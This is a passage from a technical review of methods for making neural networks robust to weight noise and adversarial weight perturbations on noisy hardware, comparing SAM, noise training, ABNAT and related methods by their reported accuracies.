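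*Incorruptible Neural Networks* suggests a more specific cause, which is that SAM's large steps along the gradient drove the weights early in training into flat regions where the gradients were too small for further learning. The paper compares SAM with training on random weight noise, using ResNet-18 on images in 100 classes. When the test noise had a standard deviation of 2% of the largest weight in each filter, SAM reached 79.1% accuracy and noise training 77.7%. At 7%, SAM reached 53.6% and noise training 61.4%. With the strongest SAM setting, accuracy at 7% noise was only 19.0%, below the 47.1% for ordinary training.

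Increasing the perturbation gradually from zero during training raised SAM's best result at 7% noise to 60.2%. The same schedule might have helped Tsai and colleagues' network, but no one seems to have tried it.

Their own alternative doesn't search during training, so the network can't overfit to a particular search. It adds a penalty based on their bound for how far a perturbation can shrink the margin, plus a penalty on large weights, and takes 31% longer per pass than ordinary training. However, accuracy under attack barely changes when the bound on the attack rises from 0.01 to 0.02. This may mean that weight PGD had stalled, so the true worst-case accuracy could be much lower than 39%.

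### Training methods of 2026

Recent methods for noisy hardware mostly aim at random errors. In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to preserve their attention patterns under weight noise. These patterns determine which parts of the input the network combines. For a small image transformer at the highest noise level, accuracy was 2.1% without protection, 58.9% with ordinary noise training, and 66.1% when noise training included a term for preserving attention patterns. Each figure is an average over 30 random draws, with the same noise strength in training and testing.

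*Incorruptible Neural Networks* likewise averages over ten draws of noise, even though SAM trains on a deliberately damaging perturbation. *Diversity-aware Weight Perturbation Promotes Robust Adaptation* (ICML 2026) gives more weight in training to examples on which differently perturbed copies of a network disagree. Its headline results, a gain of more than 15 points under severe random mismatch and 90% accuracy over a simulated year of drift, are not worst-case figures.

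In the *ABNAT* results for noise-trained networks, the standard deviation between draws is mostly below one point. A small spread in Monte Carlo testing doesn't imply that the worst case is mild.

Networks trained with noise can also overfit to that noise. In *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization* (2020), a network trained at one noise level lost accuracy sharply when the level changed. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* found a much milder effect. Networks trained with 8% noise still reached 76.2% accuracy at 2% noise, against 77.6% for networks trained at 2%, and they outperformed the other networks at 7% noise. Training with somewhat more noise than the network will face therefore seems to help against random errors, but its effect on worst-case accuracy is untested.
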